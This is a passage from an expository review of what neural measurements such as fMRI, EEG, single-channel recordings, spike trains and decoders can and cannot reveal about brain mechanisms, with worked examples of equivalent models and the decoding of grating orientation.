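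The 40% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often oxygen use really opposes the BOLD signal. But counting the unlabelled voxels as cases where the two agree would be equally wrong. A reviewer of the reanalysis objected that a non-significant result may mean either that oxygen use didn't change or that the study was too small to detect the change. Another reviewer suggested a bias that adding participants would not remove. The scans measured all the blood in a voxel, including arterial blood, but BOLD depends mainly on veins and capillaries, so voxels with a lot of arterial blood could look discordant in everyone.

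The reanalysis is also consistent with much of the original claim about negative responses. Among the voxels it could label, oxygen use changed in the same direction as BOLD in about 98% of those where BOLD rose, but in the opposite direction in about 90% of those where BOLD fell. *Task-evoked deactivations* (2026) provides separate evidence that points the same way. It compared fMRI with positron emission tomography, which used a radioactive tracer to measure the brain's glucose use. During two different tasks, BOLD fell in several regions, but glucose use didn't detectably fall in any of them. Both tasks raised glucose use across the brain as a whole. If oxygen use also rises slightly almost everywhere during a task, most regions where BOLD falls will count as discordant.

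*Characterising the Diffusion Functional Signature of Negative BOLD With Interleaved TMS‐fMRI* (de Riedmatten, Spencer and colleagues, 2026) reviews several possible causes of negative BOLD. Inhibition can narrow blood vessels, so that blood flow falls by more than oxygen use. Intense activity, as in a seizure, can use oxygen faster than the blood supplies it. It is less likely, but an active region nearby may also draw blood away. In animal recordings, neurons fired less where BOLD fell, which favours inhibition in at least some cases. This needn't conflict with the metabolic results, because inhibitory synapses also use energy, so firing could fall in a region without oxygen use falling.

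De Riedmatten and colleagues used magnetic pulses over the right motor cortex to lower the BOLD signal in the left. A scan sensitive to the slight swelling of active cells showed no matching response there. This fits inhibition better than intense activity, though a null result from 11 people is weak evidence. For now, a rise in BOLD is reasonable evidence that a region is using more oxygen, but researchers need a second kind of measurement to interpret a fall, which is poor evidence that the region is using less.

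### What a voxel averages away

Even with a perfect model of the blood, each voxel would still average over many neurons. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen's measurement model, which gives nearby activity the most weight, shows what this averaging removes. The loss depends on how quickly the neurons' preferences change across the cortex. When neighbouring neurons prefer similar stimuli, the average keeps their preference, but when preferences reverse within a voxel, they largely cancel out.

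Suppose that preference for some feature rises and falls across the cortex as a wave that repeats every λ millimetres, and that the weights follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Averaging then multiplies the height of the wave by exp(−2π²σ²/λ²). With σ = 1 mm, the surviving share is:

- 95% if the pattern repeats every 20 mm
- 45% if it repeats every 5 mm
- 0.7% if it repeats every 2 mm

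In the primary visual cortex, neurons' preferred position in the visual field changes gradually across the surface, so fMRI maps it well. Their preferred edge orientation changes over much shorter distances and mostly averages out within a voxel. Some orientation signal probably remains, because a voxel is unlikely to contain exactly equal numbers of neurons for every orientation. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen allowed for this by giving each feature in a simulated voxel a random weight between 0 and 1. Averaging also changes which stimuli look alike, since two edges with different orientations at the same place can evoke nearly the same voxel pattern even if they activate different neurons.

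Finding that a region responds to position but not to orientation therefore reveals something about the layout of its neurons, but perhaps nothing about what they compute. If the measurement model predicts that a mechanism that uses orientation would produce almost no orientation signal at the scanner's resolution, then failing to find one isn't evidence against that mechanism. The prediction depends on the width of the averaging, which includes both the voxel size and the spread of the blood response. That width varies between people, so Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen treated it as unknown and considered a range of values.

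Smaller voxels retain finer patterns, but they don't separate the signals that reach the same neurons. Olman (2023), in *What multiplexing means for the interpretation of functional MRI data*, points out that signals from the eyes predict firing in the primary visual cortex only for the first 50 to 80 milliseconds. After that, the firing also depends on neighbouring cells and on feedback from other areas. The BOLD response takes seconds, so its timing can't separate the early phase from the later one.

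Feedback alone can produce a response. When trained participants recalled particular images while looking at a blank screen, researchers could identify the images from activity in the primary visual cortex. In another experiment, participants judged an object at the edge of their vision, and the part of the cortex that represents the centre of gaze carried information about the object's features, although nothing was shown at the centre. Activity in a voxel therefore does not by itself show that the eyes sent a signal from the location the voxel represents.

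Some researchers try to separate these contributions by depth, using voxels less than a millimetre wide. The cortex has layers, and signals from the eyes arrive mainly in the middle ones, while feedback arrives mainly in those above and below. Comparing depths can show which kind of input probably dominates, but Olman notes that every depth contains both. Single neurons also combine the two, so no voxel could be small enough to isolate one.

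A better approach is to vary the inputs separately, by keeping the image at one location the same and changing what surrounds it or what the participant attends to. Any change in the response at that location must then come through other neurons. Correlations with other regions can suggest where the change came from, though Olman warns that they don't reliably show the direction of influence.

### Locating sources from the scalp

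EEG avoids the delay of the blood, because electric fields reach the scalp almost instantly. A related method, magnetoencephalography (MEG), measures the magnetic fields that the same currents produce. For both, the measurement model is a weighted sum:

v = Ls

The vector s gives the current strength at each possible source in the brain, v gives the sensor readings, and the matrix L gives the effect of each source on each sensor. Researchers calculate L from the shape of the head and the conductivity of the skull and other tissues. With 64 electrodes and 10,000 possible sources, at least 9,936 independent patterns of current produce a reading of zero at every electrode. Adding any of these patterns to a solution doesn't change how well it fits the readings.

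More electrodes would reduce this number but would not solve the problem. Hermann von Helmholtz showed in 1853 that different currents inside a conductor can produce exactly the same voltages everywhere on its surface. For example, a closed shell of equally strong sources that all point outwards produces no voltage there, because their fields cancel outside the shell. MEG also misses some currents. In a perfectly spherical head, a current that points straight out towards the scalp produces no magnetic field outside the head. Using EEG and MEG together helps, since each can detect some currents that the other misses, but some currents remain undetectable by both.

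To get a single answer, researchers have to add assumptions. Consider two electrodes and three possible sources: one under the left electrode, one under the right, and a deep one between them that reaches both electrodes at half strength. The readings are:

- left electrode = left source + 0.5 × deep source
- right electrode = right source + 0.5 × deep source

Suppose both electrodes read 1. The table shows what three common kinds of assumption would conclude.

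| Assumption | Left source | Deep source | Right source |
|---|---|---|---|
| As few sources as possible are active | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| The sum of the squared strengths is as small as possible | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| The deep source is silent, because fMRI found nothing there | 1 | 0 | 1 |

All three fit the readings perfectly, so the data can't show which assumption is right. Looking for the fewest sources makes sense when there is reason to expect one compact source, such as the start of some epileptic seizures, but it can mislead when activity is widespread. Minimising the squares always gives an answer, but it tends to make compact sources look spread out. In practice, it also usually needs a correction because it favours sources near the scalp.

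Assumptions based on anatomy are safer. The cells that contribute most to EEG lie in the cortex and point at right angles to its surface. An MRI scan of the head shows where that surface is and which way it faces, so the direction of the current at each location is known and only its strength remains unknown. This rules out many solutions, but usually leaves thousands of possible locations.

Using fMRI to choose between them adds the uncertainty about BOLD, and the two methods also respond to different aspects of neural activity. Suppose 10,000 equally active cells produce fields of one unit each, and 100 of the cells are synchronised while the rest fluctuate independently. The fields of the synchronised cells add up to 100 units. Those of the other 9,900 mostly cancel, typically leaving about √9,900 ≈ 99.5 units. One per cent of the cells therefore contributes about as much to the EEG signal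 as all the others together, while using only about one per cent of the energy. If those 100 cells fell into or out of synchrony, the EEG could change noticeably while the BOLD signal hardly changed. A researcher who ruled out the deep source because fMRI detected nothing there might therefore be wrong.

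## Working out which mechanisms the data cannot tell apart

The three assumptions in the EEG example gave different answers because two electrodes leave a whole family of answers open. If the left and right sources each get stronger by x while the deep source gets weaker by 2x, neither reading changes. When both electrodes read 1, every solution therefore has the form:

left = x, deep = 2 − 2x, right = x

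The three assumptions led to x = 0, x = 0.67 and x = 1. A researcher can find this trade-off before recording anything, because it depends only on how strongly each source affects each electrode.

Mechanisms that all predict the same data form an equivalence class. Researchers can sometimes find the class algebraically, by looking for changes to a mechanism that cancel out of the predicted signal. When the equations are too complicated for that, researchers can simulate noiseless data from one mechanism and fit rival mechanisms to the simulated data. If the simulated mechanism is the true one, this measurement cannot rule out any rival that fits perfectly.

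### Encoding models with interchangeable channels

Many encoding models in vision research describe each voxel's response as a weighted sum of the responses of hypothetical channels, each with its own preferred stimulus, such as edges at one orientation. In matrix form, B = RW, where B holds each voxel's response to each stimulus, R holds each channel's response to each stimulus, and W holds each channel's weight in each voxel. The researcher chooses R and estimates W from the data.

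Let P be any invertible matrix, meaning that another matrix, P⁻¹, undoes its effect. Multiplying by P and then by P⁻¹ changes nothing, so:

B = RW = R(PP⁻¹)W = (RP)(P⁻¹W)

RP is a new set of channels, each a mixture of the old ones, and P⁻¹W is a new set of weights that exactly compensates for the mixing. Consider two stimuli, two channels and two voxels, with semicolons separating the rows of each matrix:

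- R = [1 0; 0 1], W = [2 1; 1 3]
- P = [1 1; 0 1], P⁻¹ = [1 −1; 0 1]
- original channels: RW = [1 0; 0 1] × [2 1; 1 3] = [2 1; 1 3]
- mixed channels: (RP)(P⁻¹W) = [1 1; 0 1] × [1 −2; 1 3] = [2 1; 1 3]

Each original channel responds to only one stimulus. After mixing, the second channel responds equally to both. The two descriptions differ in what the channels detect, but they predict the same four voxel responses.

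A researcher might reasonably rule out the mixed version because it has a negative weight, which means that activity in one channel lowers the signal of one voxel. Requiring positive weights makes the class smaller but still leaves infinitely many members. For example, P = [1 0.2; 0 1] gives the weights [1.8 0.4; 1 3], which are all positive, and replacing 0.2 with any number below 1/3 also gives positive weights.

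Gardner and Liu (2019), in *Inverted Encoding Models Reconstruct an Arbitrary Model Response, Not the Stimulus*, showed why this matters for inverted encoding models, a popular method. The method estimates W from some of the data, then runs the calculation backwards on the rest to recover the channel responses. Plotted against orientation, these responses look much like a neuron's tuning curve, and researchers have used them to study attention and working memory.

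Gardner and Liu proved that if a researcher replaces the channels R with RP, where P is an invertible matrix, the estimated weights become P⁻¹W and the predicted voxel responses stay the same, even for stimuli not used to fit the model. But P also mixes the recovered channel responses, so their shape depends on which channels the researcher chose. Comparing how well the models fit cannot show which choice was right.

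Gardner and Liu demonstrated this by simulating responses to eight orientations, each shown 27 times, in 100 voxels. Each voxel contained a random mixture of neurons, and each neuron preferred a single orientation. They then analysed the data using channels with two peaks about 67° apart. These fitted exactly as well as single-peaked channels, although no neuron had two peaks. The recovered curve had two peaks when noise was low and seemed to have one when noise was high. Someone comparing the two cases might mistake the change in noise for a change in the neurons' tuning.

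Noise causes a similar problem with ordinary single-peaked channels. Liu, Cable and Gardner (2018) scanned people looking at striped patterns, and recovered broader curves when the contrast was low. Recordings from animals show that contrast doesn't change the width of neurons' orientation tuning, and in simulations, weaker responses with unchanged tuning reproduced the broader curves almost exactly. Simulating broader tuning also broadened the curve, so the width of the curve can't be used to distinguish a change in tuning from a change in the ratio of signal to noise.

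In *Inverted Encoding Models Assay Population-Level Stimulus Representations, Not Single-Unit Neural Tuning*, Sprague, Adam and colleagues (2018) agreed that the method cannot reveal the tuning of single neurons, but said this was never its purpose. They use it to compare how well a whole population represents a stimulus in different conditions. They also pointed out that Liu and colleagues had fitted a separate model for each contrast, so the curves could differ because of the fitted weights, the test data or both. They recommended fitting one model to neutral or balanced data and using it for every condition, though they accepted that low contrast might still broaden the curves.

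In a second reply, *The Importance of Considering Model Choices When Interpreting Results in Computational Neuroimaging*, Sprague, Boynton and Serences (2019) responded to the matrix argument by saying that the recovered curve is not arbitrary once the researcher has stated which channels they used. Swapping the labels "left hand" and "right hand" in an analysis is also an invertible transform, and anyone who knows about the swap can reverse it. In their simulation, neurons responded 1.8 times as strongly in one condition as in the other, and the recovered curve was larger in the condition with the stronger responses whether the channels had one peak or two.

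The transform always preserves an overall change in strength, because multiplying every response by 1.8 has the same effect before and after mixing, but it may not preserve a change in shape. If the original channels respond (1, 0) in condition A and (0.5, 0.5) in condition B, B looks broader. Multiplying by the first P above turns these responses into (1, 1) and (0.5, 1), and now A looks broader. The conditions differ in both descriptions, but which one is "broader" depends on the channels. Sprague and colleagues' defence therefore works well for finding that two conditions differ, but less well for describing how the representation changed.

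Gardner and Liu solve this problem by estimating the stimulus instead of the channel responses. They used an existing method that fits a model of the channels and the noise, then calculates the probability of each orientation given the voxel responses. Single-peaked and two-peaked channels predict the same average voxel responses to each orientation, so the most likely orientation should be the same with either. In the simulation, the two-peaked channels gave a probability curve with one peak, centred on the true orientation. The width of that curve shows how uncertain the estimate is.

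This depends on the noise model, because the method attributes some of the noise to the channels, and noise that is equal and independent across the original channels does not stay that way after mixing. Sprague and colleagues warn that ignoring this can greatly change the accuracy of the estimates.

Two models can still be compared by how well they fit the data if no invertible transform turns one into the other. Gardner and Liu cite a study of colour vision that compared a model with six channels tuned to different hues to one with four channels based on differences between the eye's cone cells. The six-channel model was more consistent with the data from one visual area.

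Before scanning, researchers can check whether each channel of one model can be written as a weighted sum of the other model's channels for the planned stimuli, and vice versa. If both are possible, the scans cannot separate the models without further assumptions about the weights or the noise. With only eight stimuli, any two sets of eight independent channels can be written in terms of each other, so adding stimuli may be the easiest way to separate the models.

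### Two diagrams for one ion channel

Ion channels are proteins that open and close a pore in a cell's membrane. A recording of the current through one shows when it is open or closed, but the protein may have several closed shapes that look identical in the recording. Modellers describe the channel as a Markov chain in which the recording cannot distinguish some of the states, like B1 and B2 in the earlier example.

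Suppose a channel has one open state, O, and two closed states, C1 and C2. The table gives two possible diagrams, with rates per second.

| | Fork: C1–O–C2 | Chain: C2–C1–O |
|---|---|---|
| From open to closed | 50 to C1, 50 to C2 | 100 to C1 |
| From closed to open | 10 from C1, 100 from C2 | 55 from C1 |
| Between closed states | none | 36.8 from C1 to C2, 18.2 from C2 to C1 |

The fork and the chain predict the same recordings. In the fork, the channel has a slow closed state and a fast one, and can open from either. In the chain, a channel in closed state C2 has to pass through closed state C1 before it can open.

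The total rate of leaving the open state is 100 per second in both diagrams, so open times follow the same exponential distribution, with a mean of 10 milliseconds.

For closed times, start with the fork. Half of the closures are in C1 and end at rate 10, and half are in C2 and end at rate 100. The probability density of a closure lasting t seconds is therefore:

f(t) = ½ × 10e^(−10t) + ½ × 100e^(−100t) = 5e^(−10t) + 50e^(−100t)

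In the chain, every closure starts in C1 but may move to C2 and back any number of times. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the channel has stayed closed for t seconds and is now in C1 or C2. They change as follows:

- dp₁/dt = −(55 + 36.8)p₁ + 18.2p₂
- dp₂/dt = 36.8p₁ − 18.2p₂

The solutions are sums of terms of the form e^(−λt), where λ satisfies λ² − (55 + 36.8 + 18.2)λ + 55 × 18.2 = 0. With unrounded rates this is λ² − 110λ + 1000 = 0, so λ is 10 or 100, the same two rates as in the fork. The density must then be ae^(−10t) + be^(−100t), and two facts determine a and b:

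- At the start of a closure the channel is certainly in C1, where it reopens at rate 55, so a + b = 55.
- Every closure ends eventually, so the density must add up to 1 over all durations, which gives a/10 + b/100 = 1.

The solution is a = 5 and b = 50, exactly as in the fork.

The order of the open and closed times does not distinguish the two diagrams either. Because each has only one open state, what happens after an opening does not depend on which closed state came before it. Successive durations are therefore independent in both diagrams, and the complete recordings have the same statistics, however long they are.

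Kienker (1989), in *Equivalence of Aggregated Markov Models of Ion-Channel Gating*, gave the general rule. Replacing the matrix of all the rates, Q, with S⁻¹QS leaves the recordings unchanged, as long as S mixes closed states only with closed states and open states only with open ones. S corresponds to P in the encoding model, but the new rates must also be valid, so none of them can be negative.

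*Modelling ion channels with a view towards identifiability* (Siekmann, 2025) reviews what such recordings can determine. For a channel in equilibrium, the number of parameters they can determine is at most twice the number of open states times the number of closed states. Here that limit is four, and the fork and the chain each have four rates. If we assume either diagram, the data determine every rate, but they can't show which diagram is right. A third diagram, with transitions between every pair of the three states, has six rates, so infinitely many combinations of rates can produce the same recording.

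The two characteristic closed times in the recording still show that there are at least two closed states. Siekmann notes that the six-rate diagram can produce closed times whose density rises and then falls. Neither the fork nor the chain can do this, so a recording with that pattern would rule out both. But the number of candidates grows very fast with the number of states. Siekmann counts 6 possible diagrams with three states, 312 with five and more than 10 billion with ten, although many of them are equivalent.

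Changing the conditions might separate the fork from the chain. Many channels open when a molecule called a ligand binds to them. Suppose the fork has two independent binding sites, while the chain needs one ligand to bind after another. Both diagrams give an average closure of 55 milliseconds at the original concentration. Doubling the concentration should double the rate of binding but leave the rate of unbinding alone:

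- **Fork:** the return rates become 20 and 200, so the average closure lasts (50 + 5)/2 = 27.5 milliseconds.
- **Chain:** the steps towards opening become 36.4 and 110, while the step from C1 back to C2 stays at 36.8. A closure then spends 9.1 milliseconds in C1 on average and 9.2 in C2, or 18.3 in total.

The test relies on these assumptions about binding. The chain could still imitate the fork if the rate from C1 to C2 also doubled, to 73.6. Siekmann derived this result in general form and points out that such an increase would be odd, because unbinding does not normally speed up when there is more ligand. But other assumptions about binding led to equivalent chains with less suspicious rates, and Siekmann leaves open whether the approach works on real data. Recording how a channel responds to sudden changes in ligand concentration may be more promising.

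### Jumps that average into a ramp

The average across trials also cannot distinguish the neuron that jumped at a different moment on each trial from one that climbed steadily on every trial. If a neuron jumps from 10 to 30 spikes a second, and is equally likely to do so at any time within one second, its average rate after t seconds is 10 + 20t. A neuron that climbs steadily from 10 to 30 over that second on every trial has the same average.

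The variance across trials distinguishes the jumping neuron from the climbing neuron. At the midpoint, the jumping neuron fires at 10 on half of the trials and at 30 on the other half. Each rate is 10 away from the mean of 20, so the variance is 100. The climbing neuron fires at 20 on every trial, so its variance is 0.

An experimenter, though, has to estimate the rate from spikes. In a tenth of a second around the midpoint, the jumping neuron would fire about one spike on average if it hadn't jumped yet and about three if it had. If spikes occur at random at the given rate, the variance of the count would be 2 for the climbing neuron and about 3 for the jumping one. With 100 trials, estimates of these variances would typically be off by 0.3 to 0.5, so an experiment could probably detect the difference. It probably couldn't with 10 trials, even though the two mechanisms are distinguishable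 in principle.

Ramps can also vary from trial to trial. In a common theory of decision-making, the brain adds up noisy evidence until the total reaches a threshold, so the firing rate of a neuron that tracks the total would climb along a different irregular path each time. If the rates on these paths had a standard deviation of 10 at the midpoint, their variance would also be 100. The distribution of rates would still differ, because jumping neurons fire at either 10 or 30, while most climbing neurons would fire at a rate near 20.

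*Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making* (Latimer, Yates and colleagues, 2015) examined neurons in the lateral intraparietal area of monkeys that were judging which way a cloud of dots was moving. The average activity of these neurons ramps up or down during such decisions, and many researchers had taken this as a sign that the neurons accumulate evidence. Latimer and colleagues fitted two models to the spikes on individual trials, one in which activity jumps between levels and one in which it follows the gradual accumulation of evidence. The jumping model described roughly three-quarters of the neurons better, and the inferred jumps carried more information about the monkeys' choices than spike counts did.

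Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016) objected in a published comment that the analysis made unsupported assumptions about when the monkeys were accumulating evidence. They also argued that accumulation explained other existing data better. Latimer and colleagues replied that they had claimed only a better statistical description of the spike trains they analysed, and that the comment did not undermine that claim.

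Part of the problem was that "ramping" covers many possible models. Zoltowski, Latimer and colleagues gave the ramping model a baseline above zero and made its output level off at high rates (*Discrete stepping and nonlinear ramping dynamics underlie spiking responses of LIP neurons during decision-making*, 2019). It then accounted for about as many neurons as the jumping model. But for many neurons, the fitted ramps fluctuated so strongly that they were hard to distinguish from jumps. The original result was thus evidence against one version of ramping, and the improved version can produce much of the same behaviour as the jumping model.

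Recording many neurons at once gives a clearer view of single trials. Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024), in *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, recorded from hundreds of neurons in the same brain area. In a small subset, the combined activity drifted and fluctuated as expected under accumulation. This is good evidence against all of these neurons jumping together, but weaker evidence against each neuron jumping at its own moment, because averaging over neurons can also turn jumps into a ramp. With 100 independent neurons like the one above, the variance of their average rate at the midpoint would be only 1, compared with 100 for a single neuron. To rule out separate jumps, researchers would have to check how each neuron's activity varies around the average.

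### Different circuits with the same output

The candidates so far have been alternative descriptions of one system. In many circuits, quite different combinations of parts can do the same job, which biologists call degeneracy.

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, studied a small circuit that drives rhythmic movements in the stomachs of lobsters and crabs. They reduced it to three model cells that fire in a fixed order, and combined 150 sets of cells with 135,000 sets of connection strengths. Of the 20,250,000 circuits, 4,047,375 (20%) produced a rhythm of the right general kind. Of these, 452,516 (2.2% of all the circuits) also matched recordings from lobsters on features such as the period and the length of each burst. Some of the matching circuits had very different connections and cell properties from one another.

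Each of these circuits only had to produce a rhythm within the normal range, so they are not exactly equivalent, and more precise measurements of the rhythm would rule out some of them. But a tighter range might also exclude healthy animals, because real circuits differ too. Schulz, Goaillard and Marder (2006) measured three potassium currents in the same identified neuron in different crabs and found that they varied two- to fourfold. There may be no single set of values to recover for the species. For one animal, measuring the currents and connections directly would narrow the set of possible circuits much faster than recording the rhythm for longer.

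Something similar happens when researchers train artificial recurrent networks, in which units feed their outputs back to one another. Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026), in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, trained 20 networks of 100 units to switch between four rhythms when given a brief signal. The training assessed only the frequency of the units' average output, so the networks were free to produce it in any way. All 20 learned the task, using a mixture of three mechanisms:

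- Different units became active.
- The same units stayed active, but a shift in average activity across the network changed the frequency at which it oscillated.
- Individual units kept oscillating at a frequency, but changed their timing so that their signals cancelled out in the average.

The mixture varied from network to network. For example, the correlation between how strongly each unit took part in the two fastest rhythms ranged from 0.46 to 0.92. Someone who recorded only the average output, much as EEG does, would see clean switching in every network and learn little about the mechanism behind it.

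The networks were more consistent in other ways. In all of them, each unit learned its own response speed in training, and the two fastest rhythms depended mainly on fast units. When Yamaguti and Nakamura stopped the fastest 10% of units from oscillating while keeping their average activity the same, the typical network lost both rhythms almost completely. Doing this to the slowest 10% left 96% of the fastest rhythm's power. A conclusion about fast units would therefore hold for most of the solutions they found, but a conclusion about which of the three mechanisms was responsible might hold for only some of them.

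Many trained networks can agree on one mechanism even when the data allow others. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 40 networks on a task in which a cue indicates which of two noisy inputs to add up. All of them found essentially the same solution, storing the running total as a position along a line of nearly stable states, so activity stayed roughly where it was when no input arrived.

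Qian and Pehlevan then trained more networks with a penalty for activity that could be used to predict the earlier network's activity. These networks also learned the task, but kept track of the total through oscillating activity. The same approach produced alternative solutions to two memory tasks. The original networks therefore shared a solution at least partly because the training method favours simple ones, and their agreement is not evidence that the brain must use that solution.

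The alternative networks usually performed slightly worse under the training conditions, and harder tests made some of the differences clearer. In a task that required remembering an angle, one alternative network did considerably better than the standard ones when the noise was high and the delay was long, but considerably worse when the memory demand was low. Behaviour alone can therefore separate some mechanisms if the experimenter makes the task hard enough in the right way.

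Their later paper, Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks*, explains one source of this variety mathematically. A network receives a number and has to reproduce it after a delay of τ. Its activity x follows dx/dt = −x + Wx, where W holds the connections between units. If b holds the input weights and c the output weights, the network solves the task whenever:

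cᵀe^((−I+W)τ)b = 1

This is one equation for a large number of connections, so infinitely many networks satisfy it and give the right answer at the right moment. If we penalize strong connections, the best network for long delays holds the number in a single pattern of activity that hardly fades. If we penalize activity, the best networks stay nearly silent for most of the delay, then amplify the signal just before the delay ends by passing it through a sequence of patterns, somewhat like a chain.

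Recording during the delay would distinguish these two extremes, since one network stays active and the other is almost silent. Adding noise inside the network would also help, because the networks with the least activity are the most sensitive to it. But a researcher who kept only the patterns of activity that account for most of the variance might miss the ones with the most influence on the output, because in the low-activity networks these were not the same patterns. Recording only some of the units would leave even more mechanisms consistent with the data.

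### Reporting what the data determine

Research on colour vision shows how to work with an equivalence class. In a colour-matching experiment, people adjust the brightness of three lights until their mixture looks the same as a test light. The results depend on which three lights the experimenter chose, so they determine the sensitivities of the eye's cones only up to an invertible linear transform. As Gardner and Liu explain, researchers had understood this since the nineteenth century. When others later measured the cones of monkeys directly, they therefore knew to check whether some linear transform would turn the measured sensitivities into the human matching results.

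In the other cases too, a researcher should report what all the mechanisms in the class have in common, which features differ, and what measurement would tell the mechanisms apart. For the ion channel, the researcher could report that there are at least two closed states, and that the recording cannot show whether the channel opens from both of them or only from one. The researcher could then propose doubling the ligand concentration, which is predicted to give average closures of 27.5 milliseconds if binding is independent and 18.3 milliseconds if it is sequential.

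## Decoding: what follows when information can be read from a signal

When researchers can decode a stimulus from recorded activity, they have good evidence that the signal contains information about the stimulus, but not that neurons code this information in a particular way or that the brain uses it. A decoder can reach the same accuracy with mechanisms that code the stimulus quite differently, or that carry information about it without ever using it.

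### Training and testing a decoder

Kamitani and Tong (2005), in *Decoding the visual and subjective contents of the human brain*, scanned four people who were looking at gratings, which are patterns of parallel stripes. The gratings had eight orientations, 22.5° apart, and each person saw each orientation 20 to 24 times, for 16 seconds at a time. Kamitani and Tong averaged each voxel's signal over the 16 seconds, so every presentation became a list of numbers, one per voxel. They then built a detector for each orientation, which adds up the voxels with different weights:

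g = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Here x₁ is the response of the first voxel, w₁ is its weight, and w₀ is a constant. During training, an algorithm sets the weights so that each detector's output is higher for its own orientation than for the others. To decode a new pattern, the researcher runs it through all eight detectors and picks the orientation whose detector gives the highest output.

A decoder has to be tested on patterns it was not trained on. Kamitani and Tong used 400 voxels and fewer than 200 presentations per person. With more voxels than presentations, a weighted sum can almost always separate the training patterns perfectly, even if their orientation labels are random. They therefore trained the decoder on all but one scanning run, tested it on the remaining run, and repeated this for every run. The typical error was between 18° and 31°, depending on the person, while guessing would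 give 53°. For the two people who came back more than a month later, a decoder trained on the first day worked almost as well on the new scans.

No single voxel was very informative, so the accuracy came from combining them. Suppose that half of 100 voxels respond 0.5 units more to vertical stripes and the other half respond 0.5 units more to horizontal ones, with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 1. Guessing the orientation from one voxel is right 60% of the time. The average of all 100 doesn't help, because its expected value is the same for both orientations. But subtracting the total of one half from the total of the other gives the right answer 99% of the time.

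Kamitani and Tong used only weighted sums because a more flexible decoder might compute the orientation itself. They gave the pixels of the gratings as an example. The stripes shifted position at random, so no pixel was consistently brighter for one orientation, and a weighted sum of pixels could not identify the orientation. A nonlinear decoder could have, but the orientation tuning would then have been in the decoder. Since a weighted sum of voxels did work, at least some voxels must have responded differently to different orientations. But the detectors' smooth tuning curves don't show how neurons are tuned, and neither do the curves from inverted encoding models.

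The distinction between what a signal contains and what a decoder adds matters more as decoders become more powerful. Kamitani Lab now describes decoding as a pipeline in which a "translator" turns brain activity into the internal features of an artificial network, and a "generator" turns those features into an image or a sound. A generator that has learned what photographs look like can fill in plausible detail, so a sharp picture is not evidence that all of its detail was present in the brain activity.

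### Where does the orientation signal come from?

Neurons in the primary visual cortex that prefer the same orientation sit together in columns. *Stimulus vignetting and orientation selectivity in human visual cortex* (Roth, Heeger and Merriam, 2018) reports that the full set of orientations repeats about every 2 mm in humans. A voxel 3 mm wide should therefore contain columns for every orientation, so most of the orientation signal should average out.

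Kamitani and Tong suggested that some signal remains because voxels sample the columns unevenly. They simulated 100,000 columns and 100 voxels, shifting the voxels slightly from trial to trial to mimic head movement. Decoding was poor when the preferred orientation changed at a regular rate across the cortex, but became about as good as in the real data when they added small irregularities. The simulation showed only that irregularities in the columns could explain the real result.

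Kamitani and Tong also tested other explanations. If different gratings had caused different eye movements, the movements would have affected both halves of the brain. But when they showed a separate grating on each side, activity in each hemisphere predicted the orientation on the opposite side with 96% accuracy and the one on its own side with only 55%, close to guessing. Another possible explanation was radial bias, where voxels respond more strongly to lines that point towards the centre of gaze. To remove it, they divided the voxels into 16 sectors around the centre of gaze and made the average response of each sector the same on every trial. The typical error rose only from 22.7° to 26.7°, which suggested that most of the information was local.

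Other researchers came to think that a coarse radial map of this kind was the main source. Roth and colleagues describe a test in which experimenters moved the scanner's slices by half a voxel, or 1 mm. Each voxel then contained a different mixture of columns, so decoding should have failed if it relied on the mixture, but accuracy didn't detectably change. This counts against columns as the main source. However, a voxel moved by half its width still contains half its original tissue, so perhaps we should have expected accuracy to drop rather than collapse.

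A map that changes slowly across the whole area can't be the only source of the orientation signal either. *Local opposite orientation preferences in V1* (Alink, Walther and colleagues, 2017) found 2 mm voxels with reliably opposite preferences mixed together in one small patch of the primary visual cortex, and orientation could be decoded from either group. This finer signal could come from irregular columns, but Kamitani and Tong had already pointed out that an uneven arrangement of blood vessels could produce the same local biases even if the columns were perfectly regular.

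Roth and colleagues (2018) examined an explanation that doesn't require voxels to prefer any orientation. When vertical stripes are seen through a round window, they run into the edge at the top and bottom but alongside it at the sides. The edge therefore changes the pattern differently at different places, adding stripe widths and orientations that the grating doesn't contain. They call this vignetting. They simulated voxels that added up the responses of neurons of all orientations equally, and these voxels still responded more to stripes pointing towards the centre of gaze. Blurring the edge doesn't remove the effect, because any change in contrast has a similar effect.

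To test this, Roth and colleagues overlaid the gratings with either rings or wedges. The model predicted that switching from rings to wedges would rotate the voxels' apparent preferences by 90°, although the gratings underneath were the same. Scans of 13 people confirmed the prediction. A decoder trained and tested with the same overlay was accurate. When they trained it with one overlay and tested it with the other, it did worse than guessing, so its errors were systematic. Shifting all the labels by 90° restored nearly all of its accuracy.

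The results were the same whether voxels were about 2 mm or 0.9 mm wide. Smaller voxels average over fewer columns, so a signal from columns should have become stronger, though the spread of the blood response would have limited any gain. A signal from the edge should not have changed. The edge therefore dominated in these experiments, but columns may still have contributed a little. The model's predicted preferences for individual voxels correlated with the measured ones at only 0.26 for rings and 0.20 for wedges. Noise probably explains some of the gap, but de Lange and Ekman (2018), in *Framing orientation selectivity*, note that with such modest correlations, other sources could also contribute.

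One of these turned out to be a real preference among neurons. In *Natural scene sampling reveals reliable coarse-scale orientation tuning in human V1*, Roth, Kay and Merriam (2022) used scans of eight people who had each seen 9,000 to 10,000 photographs. They fitted two encoding models to each voxel. Both included the effects of vignetting, but only one allowed the voxel to prefer some orientations over others. On average the models predicted new responses equally well, each explaining about 3% of the variance. The model with orientation tuning predicted better than the other in voxels with a strong signal, but it had 57 parameters instead of 8, so it tended to fit noise in voxels with a weak signal.

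The preferences it found formed a smooth, mostly radial map. The map hardly changed when the researchers first removed everything that the simpler model could explain, so vignetting as they modelled it could not have produced the map. This rules out the edge as the only source of coarse orientation signals in fMRI. Roth and colleagues did not train a decoder or measure how much finer patterns would add, so, as they acknowledge, their result doesn't show which signal Kamitani and Tong's decoder relied on.

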